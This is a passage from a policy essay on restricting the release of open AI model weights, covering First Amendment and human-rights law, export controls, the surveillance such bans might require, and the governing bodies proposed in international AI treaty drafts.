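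Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code. Defense Distributed disagrees. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company tells the Supreme Court that the ruling breaks with a consensus among appeals courts. It wants judges to treat code that communicates something as speech from the start and to consider the code's function later, when deciding whether the government can justify its rule. It also points out that a district court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's list two weeks after the ruling and refused temporary relief to another publisher.

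As of early December 2026, the Supreme Court had not decided whether to hear *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The docket shows that the Court asked New Jersey for a response in September and that the state filed one on November 25. A ruling for the company would help people who publish weights by making it easier to get a court to consider whether a restriction is justified. They could still lose on that question, as Corley did.

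### Do weights resemble source code?

People write and read source code, whereas a computer produces weights during training. Rozenshtein argues that even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by looking at its weights. He concludes that weights are mainly instructions to a machine and therefore resemble object code. PGP's source code fitted in a book, but Kimi K3's weights would fill more than 900 million pages at 3,000 numbers to a page, and reading them all would reveal almost nothing about what the model can do.

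Researchers do learn from weights by analyzing them with other software, but Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make weights speech. He uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over and let the other person take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover every object a person could learn from.

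By contrast, Michael Dolan, a senior legal executive at the Linux Foundation, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that weights are "basically data at that point." He was talking about copyright, which generally requires human creativity, but his description might help publishers in a speech case because the Supreme Court wrote in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about records of doctors' prescriptions, that creating and sharing information is speech. The Third Circuit, however, treated that sentence as a passing remark that did not decide the case. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, an article on European copyright, calls each weight "a simple instruction", which is closer to Rozenshtein's view. The software that runs a model reads the weights as data, and the weights determine what the software does, so both descriptions are partly right and neither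 can decide a speech case.

How people use the weights is a better guide to whether they are protected. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that other scientists could check the method, and they could describe that exchange to a court. A company that posts weights so that businesses can run a customer-service chatbot would find it harder to name an idea the file expresses. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the researchers might therefore get protection the company doesn't. *Corley* would help both somewhat more, because in that case the Second Circuit extended protection to object code.

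Legal writers disagree about how serious the issue is. Paradis (2024) argues that lawmakers' focus on AI models raises "significant, even urgent, First Amendment questions", at least for language models. He begins with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects social media companies' choices about which posts to show. A developer could argue by analogy that training a model to answer in a certain way involves similar choices, and that the weights record them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written by people who disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, calls the First Amendment case against the bill "quite weak", including the complaint that it would hinder the distribution of weights. SB 1047 did not forbid publication, though, so this assessment applies less well to a limit on release.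 Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about ordinary commercial releases. He argues only against a general right to distribute weights, and he accepts exceptions. For example, he thinks the First Amendment would apply if someone posted a model to protest AI regulation, though the government could still win. He gives too little consideration to researchers, for whom a published model can be evidence.

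### What a model writes

Whether a model's answers are speech is a separate question. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that they aren't, because a model has no intentions, and that users therefore have no free-speech right to receive them. If courts agree, publishers can't claim protection for weights on the grounds that the weights produce protected text.

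Model weights aren't automatically speech, but restricting them could still violate the First Amendment. The same is true of a printing press, which is a machine that produces newspapers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the large amounts of ink and paper that newspapers use. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about video games. He doesn't think a game's object code is speech, but he argues that the government couldn't ban its sale, because the ban would stop people from playing.

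By that reasoning, a release limit is easier to defend than a ban on use. Most people use AI through a company's servers, so they could still ask questions and receive answers under a release limit. Miotti's ban on possession and use would give them a much stronger complaint. Even under a release limit, some could say that closed models aren't an adequate substitute, for instance if every company offering them refused to allow discussion of a political subject.

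### What the government would have to prove

If a court found that weights were not speech, the government would need only a rational reason for restricting them, and it would almost certainly win. If the court found that the First Amendment applied, the outcome would depend on which test it used:

- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies when a law restricts speech without being aimed at its message. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires.
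- *Strict scrutiny* normally applies when a law singles out speech because of its content. The government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly written law, and it usually loses if a less restrictive law would work as well.
- *Prior restraint* is a court order or permit system that stops expression before publication. Judges presume that it is unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to stop a film, and to prove its case there.

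The government has occasionally won even when it tried to stop publication in advance. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), it asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to block a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only public sources. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a country get one sooner. He blocked it because he thought wrongly suppressing an article would do less harm than wrongly allowing one that could contribute to a nuclear war. Six months later the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, and the magazine published its article. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it is weak precedent, but the drafters of AI treaties similarly weigh an irreversible danger against the loss of a publication.

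*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how a court could avoid deciding whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. It also deferred substantially to the government's predictions about national security. Judges could treat limits on releasing weights the same way. However, the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and the TikTok law targeted a foreign government's control of an app more than the publication of a file.

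### A ban on posting large models

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to post the weights of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and a university laboratory wants to publish a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP alongside a paper about how the model represents human languages. The laboratory's lawyers would describe the weights as evidence for the paper, and a judge could well find that the First Amendment applies. Lawyers looking for a test case would therefore prefer this laboratory to Meta.

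The court would then ask whether the statute targets content. It probably doesn't, because a limit based on computation applies regardless of a model's subject or opinions, so intermediate scrutiny would be likely. A statute that banned models able to explain how to make a pathogen would be riskier for the government, because it would depend on the information in a model's answers and might therefore face strict scrutiny. This is a problem for regulators, since a limit based on dangerous capabilities fits the risk much better than one based on computation. Congress could reduce the problem by describing the capability as an action, such as breaking into a computer without human help, because a model that can do this is more like Corley's unlocking program than a textbook.

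Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the danger is real and that the statute would meaningfully reduce it. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions in 2024, but the government could now cite Epoch AI's Firefox tests. It would have more trouble defending the threshold. Dozens of models had already passed it by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3 has been available for download since 2024. The statute would forbid posting a harmless model of that size even after the government had tested it. Americans could also keep downloading equally strong models from foreign websites, so the ban might prevent little harm.

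The statute would therefore be vulnerable even if judges deferred to the government as they did in the TikTok case. A threshold near the frontier and an exemption for models that pass a test would give the government a much better chance. However, an exemption that requires official permission makes the law a permit system, which raises the problem of prior restraint. A flat ban with punishment afterward is not a prior restraint in the strict sense, although it stops publication just as effectively. Congress could largely solve the permit system's problem by giving the agency clear standards and a short deadline, and by letting developers who are refused permission go straight to court.

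The MIRI draft's cap on training is easier to defend against the speech objection than a ban on publication, because training a model is conduct more than speech. The draft's ban on sharing Banned Research is much harder to defend, because it would cover papers and source code. Rozenshtein, who argues that weights are not generally protected, contrasts them with these materials, so a challenger would have a stronger case against this ban than against a limit on releasing weights.

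### Would a treaty settle the matter?

A treaty can't override the US Constitution. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try soldiers' family members there, and one of those courts convicted her without a civilian jury. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits, and later rulings have treated this as settled.

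The Supreme Court applied the principle to speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A law in Washington, D.C. banned signs near a foreign embassy if they would bring its government into disrepute. The law's defenders cited the country's duty under international law to protect the dignity of foreign diplomats. The justices struck down the ban and said that an interest does not automatically become compelling because international law recognizes it. The sponsors of a release limit therefore couldn't defend it in an American court simply by citing a treaty.

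A treaty could still strengthen the government's evidence. If China and every other capable country had accepted the same limit, a challenger could no longer argue that Americans would download foreign models instead.

If courts struck down the ban anyway, the treaty would still bind the United States under international law to a restriction that it had no constitutional power to impose. American negotiators could avoid this with a reservation, a formal statement that a country doesn't accept part of a treaty. The United States made one in 1992 when it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to protect free speech from the covenant's ban on propaganda for war. Other governments might refuse a similar reservation to a release limit, since it could leave American developers free to publish weights.

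Not every country bars treaties that conflict with its constitution. The Dutch parliament can approve one if two-thirds of the votes in each chamber support it. A Dutch developer would then have to rely mainly on human-rights treaties for free-speech protection.

### Article 19 and Article 10

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart "information and ideas of all kinds", across borders and through any medium. A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only if the restriction is necessary to respect the rights or reputations of others or to protect national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 2011 that a government must identify the specific threat, show a direct connection between the threat and the expression, and use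 the least intrusive measure that would work.

The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but Americans generally can't enforce it in US courts. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. China has ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, which the United States has signed but not ratified, so neither treaty gives developers in both countries a common standard.

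Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people in 46 countries an enforceable right to receive and impart information without interference by public authorities. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve one of the listed aims, such as national security, public safety or preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society". To judge necessity, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to it, and gives governments some latitude on both questions.

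No international court appears to have decided whether weights count as information, but the European Court of Human Rights might not find the question difficult. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to receive a Soviet television channel by satellite dish, and the court held that Article 10 of the European Convention protects the means of sending and receiving information as well as its content. If the court extended this reasoning to weights, it could then consider whether a limit on releasing them was necessary.

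The European Court of Human Rights' 1991 *Spycatcher* ruling suggests how it might treat limits on releasing weights. British courts had ordered newspapers not to print material from a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European court said that prior restraints require very careful scrutiny but are not always forbidden. It accepted the orders up to July 1987, when an American publisher released the book, but found that they violated Article 10 after that because the information was no longer secret. A government could probably defend delaying the first release of a dangerous model more easily than punishing people who repost a model already available worldwide. Miotti's ban on possessing existing models would be especially vulnerable.

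### Published weights under US export rules

Open-weight developers have long relied on an exemption in American export law. The Commerce Department's regulations generally don't cover software and technology published without restrictions, so a developer who puts weights online for everyone usually needs no licence. In January 2025 the department issued a rule controlling the weights of the strongest closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted published weights. Four months later it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that several analyses call the exemption a loophole. Nothing made public by early December 2026 appears to have ended the exemption.

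The order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 did not depend on publication. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds: a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Treating a model as an item under those rules and treating access to it as an export were both new. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) finds it unsettled what counts as exporting AI when the weights stay in the United States and foreigners only query them.

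Posting weights for anyone to download looks more like an ordinary export, because foreigners get the file itself. But the exemption normally applies once the file is public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of published weights. Officials would have to act before publication, and it is unclear whether they could use a letter like the one to Anthropic to require a licence for the posting.

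The procedure behind the letter would be hard to defend in a speech case. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. The Ninth Circuit objected to similar defects in *Bernstein*.

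The department's rules exempt published files, but since 2020 they have covered gun files posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer. The department could make a similar exception for weights above a threshold, which would create an American release limit without a new act of Congress. A developer who was refused a licence could then challenge officials' discretion as Bernstein did, but would have a weaker claim that the file is expression.

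## Would enforcement require surveillance of ordinary users?

Lawsuits and export licences work on developers who publish under their own names. But other people can also copy the weights and pass them on, and a government would have to find those people to stop them. Critics therefore predict that a ban would end with officials watching everyone's computers. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post about an earlier MIRI paper on halting AI development, calls the paper's plan to track chips and build kill switches into them an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap".

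Enforcement would require surveillance of ordinary users under some bans but not others. Governments could enforce a ban at large training sites, through developers, at the websites that host models, on networks, or on people's own devices. Each of these options affects more people than the one before it.

### Chips in monitored sites

The MIRI draft relies mainly on monitoring chips. Under Article V, any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each government has 120 days to find these clusters and register every chip's location, type and, where possible, serial number. If one government suspects another of hiding a cluster, it can request a challenge inspection. If the United States and China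 both agree, the suspected country must give access within 24 hours.

Large sites are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues point out that one H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 10,000 of them shows up in satellite images. Finding smaller clusters takes ordinary police work. For clusters of about 16 chips, they rely mostly on self-reporting by owners, payments to owners who hand chips over, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. They expect registration of the smallest clusters to continue into the second year, although their Article V allows only 120 days.

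Scher (2025) conceded in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that small data centers were "much harder" to find and that he was counting on most owners to obey the law. The plan's threshold at the time was eight H100s, and he stressed that the plan did not cover gaming hardware.

Few private individuals would notice such a system. The draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100's worth of capacity, without registering every chip. Someone with a gaming computer could ignore the rules, but a university department with three eight-chip servers in one building would have to comply. Small clusters and secret government projects might escape detection. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own proposal for a US-Chinese deal called Plan A, estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing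 chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would leave 150,000 untraced out of every ten million.

The United States is already moving toward some of this. The 2025 AI Action Plan endorses location verification to enforce export controls on chips, as Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* noted. In January 2026 the Trump administration also began requiring chipmakers to make bank-style identity checks on certain customers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That post compares Plan A's chip rules to the controls on the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies but have not created a police state. The comparison is fair for chips in data centers.

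Chip monitoring could still affect ordinary people through the data centers that serve them. Article VII lets inspectors rerun some of the work a data center's owner has declared, to check that the site isn't secretly training a model. If that work is answering customers' questions, rerunning it might expose what they asked. Scher and colleagues recognize that these chips may hold sensitive user data and want verification methods that reveal as little as possible, but they leave those methods to later research.

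### How the line would fall

The 16-H100 threshold works only while dangerous training needs far more chips than that. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval. They would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft bans training, and few people would wait that long.

Better algorithms would shorten the wait. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after *n* years, matching the capability of a 10^24 FLOP run would take 10^24 / 3^*n* FLOP. After four years that is 10^24 / 81, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same 16 chips would finish in nine days. The table extends the calculation to a single H100 and to a hypothetical home computer a tenth as fast.

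| Years of threefold improvement | 16 H100s | One H100 | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 32 years | 320 years |
| 2 | 81 days | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| 4 | 9 days | 144 days | 4 years |
| 6 | 1 day | 16 days | 160 days |
| 8 | 3 hours | 2 days | 18 days |

To keep catching the same models, the coalition would have to lower its threshold to one H100 after about two and a half years, and to a fifth of one, roughly a top gaming card, after four. Scher and colleagues list no method for finding single H100s, and their timetable gives "Never" as the date for registering them. Computation also gets cheaper, by 30 percent a year according to Astral Codex Ten, so the capacity that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $120,000 four years later.

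The calculation in some ways exaggerates how soon the problem would arrive. A home computer may lack the memory to train a large model however long it runs, and methods that save computation in a huge run may save less in a small one. Scher and colleagues also don't expect a 10^24 run with 2025 algorithms to produce a dangerous model, and chose the figure partly to leave a margin. If danger began at 10^26 instead, every date in the table would be about four years later. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years' progress at once.

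Critics who expect monitoring to spread are right about a cap with no limits on research, and Scher and colleagues agree. They write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". This is why the draft restricts research on algorithms and chips as well as large training runs. The aim is to monitor the work of a much smaller number of people instead of everyone's computers.

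### Interviews with researchers

Article IX lists ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones. They could also track where those people are employed and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Article X would protect people from retaliation if they report a hidden cluster or secret project in good faith. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts would not bind whistleblowers, and member states would offer them and their families asylum.

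Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Interviewing a share of the 5,000 would be intrusive for them but wouldn't affect anyone else. But a small group with common hardware might also find a better training method, and Scher and colleagues admit that such groups are hard to detect. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. If officials tried to fix it by monitoring more people, they would soon reach hobbyists. Hugging Face had eight million users in April 2025, and many of them adapt models in their spare time.

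A researcher's own government may send an official to sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign officials, but someone who knows of a secret state project is unlikely to mention it in front of a colleague of the people running it. The confidential reporting channels in Article X are more useful for revealing such a project, provided the researcher can leave the country afterward.

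Open-source developers have reason to object to these provisions even if they never publish a large model. They work in public, so officials could easily find them, and two governments might ask a volunteer who releases a more efficient training method to explain it.

A limit on releases needs much less than this. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, their governments know who they are, and a law can forbid them to publish its weights. Plan A would stop big companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, and Astral Codex Ten says it involves no search for existing ones because it would end the supply at the source. Something similar could happen without a treaty. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If Beijing told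 its leading laboratories to stop publishing, most of the strongest open models would have no successors, even without a search of anyone's computer.

Rules for developers don't reach models that are already public, developers in countries outside the agreement, or thieves and employees who leak a file.

### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The sites could remove what they hosted, but people kept sharing the files with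 each other. Within days of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about what a determined government could do. Meta had only copyright claims and licence terms, and little reason to keep enforcing them, since it published LLaMA's successor itself that July. The leak does show that a release limit can't depend on approved researchers keeping weights private if hundreds of them receive copies. Structured access avoids this risk because researchers use the model without receiving its weights.

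Hosting sites are still worth regulating, because most people get models from a few of them. Officials would have to require these sites to check uploads against a list of banned models. This would affect everyone who shares models there, including people whose harmless model resembles a banned one, but it would not require anyone to look at a private computer. The United States has no settled rule on this. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a site about security policy, it is unclear whether platforms like Hugging Face should be legally required to run basic integrity checks on the models they serve to Americans. The article suggests that Congress extend software liability law to cover distribution. According to Lawfare, the administration was reportedly considering an order in summer 2026 that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

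Businesses would mostly obey such a rule because a company that openly sells access to a banned model is easy to find and sue. The people who evaded it would be those willing to look for the file elsewhere.

### What file-sharing lawsuits achieved

How easily people can share a model depends partly on its size. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 4 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, about the size of a high-definition film. Over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, the 16-gigabyte version downloads in 21 minutes. Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would take two and a half days, which is inconvenient, but the download can be done in stages.

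Record companies spent years trying to stop people from sharing files much smaller than model weights. In 2001 an American court order led to the closure of Napster, which kept a central index of its users' songs, and users moved to networks without one. From 2003 to 2008 the US recording industry sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 people. Its investigators joined the networks, noted the internet addresses of people offering songs, and asked courts to make internet providers name the customers. The method produced mistakes, and in 2003 the industry dropped a case against a 66-year-old sculptor whose computer could not run the program she had supposedly used.

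In 2010 France created an agency that sent millions of warnings to suspected file sharers. In its first decade, the agency cost about €82 million and led to about €87,000 in fines. Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, a popular index of BitTorrent links, in 2006 and again in 2014, and the site came back both times.

Enforcement made piracy riskier and pushed businesses toward legal services, which helped the industry a lot because it only needed most people to pay. A ban on dangerous weights would need to stop almost everyone. If a million people wanted a model that could help build a biological weapon and enforcement stopped 99.9 percent of them, a thousand would still have it. This difference in aims is the best reason to expect that a ban on sharing weights would become more intrusive over time.

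The recording industry's investigators saw only people who had joined a public network. Internet providers would have to inspect everyone's traffic to catch private transfers. Encryption hides the contents of that traffic, so a provider would see only that a customer had received 16 gigabytes, which could equally be a video game or a backup. Providers could block known sites, but people can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. A government that wanted to stop private transfers would have to restrict VPNs and encryption, which would do great harm to people who have never heard of model weights.

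Controls on chips could partly make up for a failure to control the largest files. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need 18 H100s to hold it in the chips' own memory. That is just above the MIRI draft's threshold, so the chips would have to be in a monitored site. If inspectors also checked which models those sites ran, they could make a stolen copy hard to use at full speed. However, the threshold is based on computing speed, not memory. Nvidia's H200 calculates no faster than the H100 but holds 141 gigabytes, so about a dozen of them could run the compressed model and stay below the threshold. Small models don't need this much hardware, so anyone with a copy could run one outside a monitored site.

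### Scanning private devices

Looking for copies that people keep to themselves requires searching their devices. Governments and companies have already argued over a similar plan to look for images of child sexual abuse.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to its online storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with those of known abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called this a back door. It argued that the scanner could not be limited to abuse images, because governments would press Apple to search for other material. The Center for Democracy & Technology organized a protest letter from more than 90 groups. Within weeks, researchers produced harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of other pictures. Apple abandoned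 the plan in December 2022.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to detect child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted conversations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and many security researchers objected that a service can't scan encrypted messages without weakening the protection for everyone. By November 2025 the EU's member governments had dropped compulsory scanning from their version of the law.

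EFF's objection would apply more strongly to weights. Democratic governments hesitated to make companies search for abuse images, even though these are illegal to possess in most countries and have almost no legitimate use. Many people would have lawful reasons to keep a model. Scanning would also work less well for weights than for images. Altering a single weight changes a file's exact fingerprint, and a looser fingerprint based on the general pattern of the numbers fails if the owner encrypts the file. The scanner would then have to monitor the computer's memory while the model runs. Owners of computers with open-source operating systems could remove the scanner, unless manufacturers locked the machines.

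Plan A shows how a training cap might also reach home computers. It estimates that training one frontier model would require linking together 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, the plan would tax it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects this to happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and argues that Plan A's measures are standard regulation, like auditing factories and imposing taxes, not a surveillance state. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the plan would stop her husband from ever buying a useful home computer again. She exaggerates, since a chip that can't train AI could still do most other work. But a restriction built into every computer takes some control away from its owner even if nobody is watching,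 and people who run open-source software value that control for its own sake.

### The reply on authoritarian misuse

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their plan, such as centralized AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers, for authoritarian purposes. But they argue that the race to superintelligence carries a much greater risk, because a handful of people might end up controlling the technology. They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear sites, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans.

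The comparison with the race is reasonable for readers who share their forecast. The appeal to existing surveillance is weaker because it shows only that a government can do these things, which nobody disputed, and EFF and its allies object to much of that surveillance too.

The proposal lists three safeguards (control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency) but gives little detail. Shared control would make it harder for one government to use the system against a foreign rival, but each state would do most of the monitoring at home and could still use its new register of chips and researchers against its own critics. Article IX calls for confidentiality to protect individuals, but the draft doesn't appear to give researchers a court or official to complain to.

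Drafters could borrow a better safeguard from the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law requires the government to get a warrant when an owner refuses an inspection. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for regulating private companies, but not for this protection. Drafters could also forbid police and tax authorities from using information from AI inspections, and require the destruction of records about people who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

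### Whose privacy each rule threatens

A training cap mainly threatens the privacy of researchers and of organizations that own many chips. It would not put ordinary users under surveillance in the first few years, but it might later if algorithms keep improving despite the research ban. Surveillance of ordinary users also becomes more likely if governments wait, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor what people ask it to do.

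A release limit that applies only to developers and hosting sites requires no searches of anyone's computer, but users would still lose some privacy. Someone who runs a model at home can ask about an illness or a legal problem without telling a company. If new models were available only as online services, that person would have to use an older model or accept the company's monitoring. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that about a dozen of its employees had debated whether to report a Canadian user to the authorities, months before the user killed eight people in February 2026. The case shows why some people want a model that no company can monitor. Astral Codex Ten cites it as evidence that people already live with surveillance and argues that Plan A, which calls for companies not to keep such records, could reduce it.

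Rules about who may use a closed model create a need for identity checks. Khawam explains that when the U.S. government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. A company that expected such orders would have good reason to ask all its customers for passports.

Privacy groups don't all agree about open models. CDT (2024) warned US officials that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told them that open models are easier for outsiders to assess but make it harder to hold anyone liable for harm. Both were discussing American policy, not a treaty.

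The objection is strongest against a ban on sharing or possessing weights, such as the one in Miotti's draft. Governments could enforce even that ban without mass scanning. Police could charge people whose copies they found during other investigations, as they do with most contraband, and companies would delete theirs to avoid the risk of prosecution. But many private copies would remain, and a government that regarded each one as a potential catastrophe would be under constant pressure to search for more. To avoid that pressure, drafters could limit the ban to developers and commercial hosts and explicitly bar governments from searching private devices for weights, but some leaked models would then stay in circulation.

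## Who would decide which models may be published?

Even a ban that applies only to developers and hosting sites needs someone to decide which models it covers. Open-source developers and their allies worry that an unaccountable body would make this decision. Most of their arguments are about national licences, so applying them to a treaty usually means extending them. Two of the treaty drafts describe their governing bodies in enough detail to check this worry against the text.

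### Two governments and a technical body

Article III of the MIRI draft puts an Executive Council in charge of the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and MIRI writes that they may "perhaps ultimately" be the only ones. The council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves surprise inspections, but only when all its members agree. It can invite other governments of its choice to join a debate, but they don't vote.

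A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. It keeps the list of methods that developers may use in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, classifies research as controlled or banned, and proposes changes to the thresholds. Any council member can veto the body's decisions. The council appoints the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them.

Neither body would decide which models may be published, because the draft has no clause on releasing weights. The two bodies would decide who may train a medium-sized model and which research people may share. If governments added a limit on releasing weights, they would probably have the same bodies make those decisions too.

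If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can, without waiting for the council, change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. For example, if a volunteer planned to publish a training method that the current definitions allow but that would cut the computation needed for training tenfold, the Director-General could ban it the day before. The ban would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

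A temporary ban makes sense because nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. But under the draft, the Director-General could reissue the ban on the thirty-first day and would not have to publish any evidence. The draft also doesn't make clear whether one council member could veto an emergency change before the thirty days are up.

### What the other drafts propose

The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website spreads power more widely. Every member state would have one vote in a yearly conference, which would elect ten members of a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats, but without vetoes. Most decisions would need only a majority, and ten members would make a quorum, so six could change the global training cap over the objections of both the United States and China, which neither government seems likely to accept.

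Other plans give experts more power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes that a network of national AI safety institutes audit developers and pause development if the risks are unacceptable. In ControlAI's plan for a regulator, an AI Safety Board would set the thresholds for licences. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, separate the roles more clearly, with a political council, a scientific commission, an agency and a way to settle disputes. Miotti leaves the enforcing agency to later negotiations.

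*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* takes the danger of an overly powerful agency most seriously. Under its proposal, one international agency would control most of the computing power for frontier AI, but states would keep their own means of halting dangerous work, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention, and could use them against the agency too. That might restrain a tyrannical agency, but it wouldn't help a small developer whose application the agency had rejected.

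### An application from Nairobi

Imagine a nonprofit in Nairobi that wants to train a model for East African languages and publish its weights, code and methods. Kenya has joined the MIRI draft's agreement but has no council seat. The training run needs 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the cap, and would take about five weeks on 64 H100s in a monitored facility. The nonprofit has also invented a better way to split Swahili words into tokens.

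1. *Request.* Kenya's government has to report the run to the technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The draft has no procedure for a nonprofit whose own government won't file the report.
2. *Technical check.* The inspectors find that the new way of splitting words isn't on the list of approved methods. The nonprofit can ask the technical body's Research Controls division whether the method counts as restricted research. The division is supposed to answer such questions, but it has no deadline. The draft also doesn't explain how a developer gets a method onto the list or what evidence would be enough.
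3. *Decision.* The nonprofit goes back to an approved method. The Chinese inspector at the site gives written approval, but the American inspector withholds it, which is enough to stop the run. The draft requires approvals in writing but doesn't require reasons for a refusal, and it sets no deadline. It names some things inspectors must check, but doesn't limit them to those grounds.
4. *Review.* The nonprofit has nobody to appeal to. Kenya can raise a concern with the United States, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. If Kenya is still dissatisfied, it can ask the Executive Council to step in. The council acts by consensus, so the United States can block a ruling against its own inspector.

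The nonprofit could still train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of what it wanted, without asking anyone.

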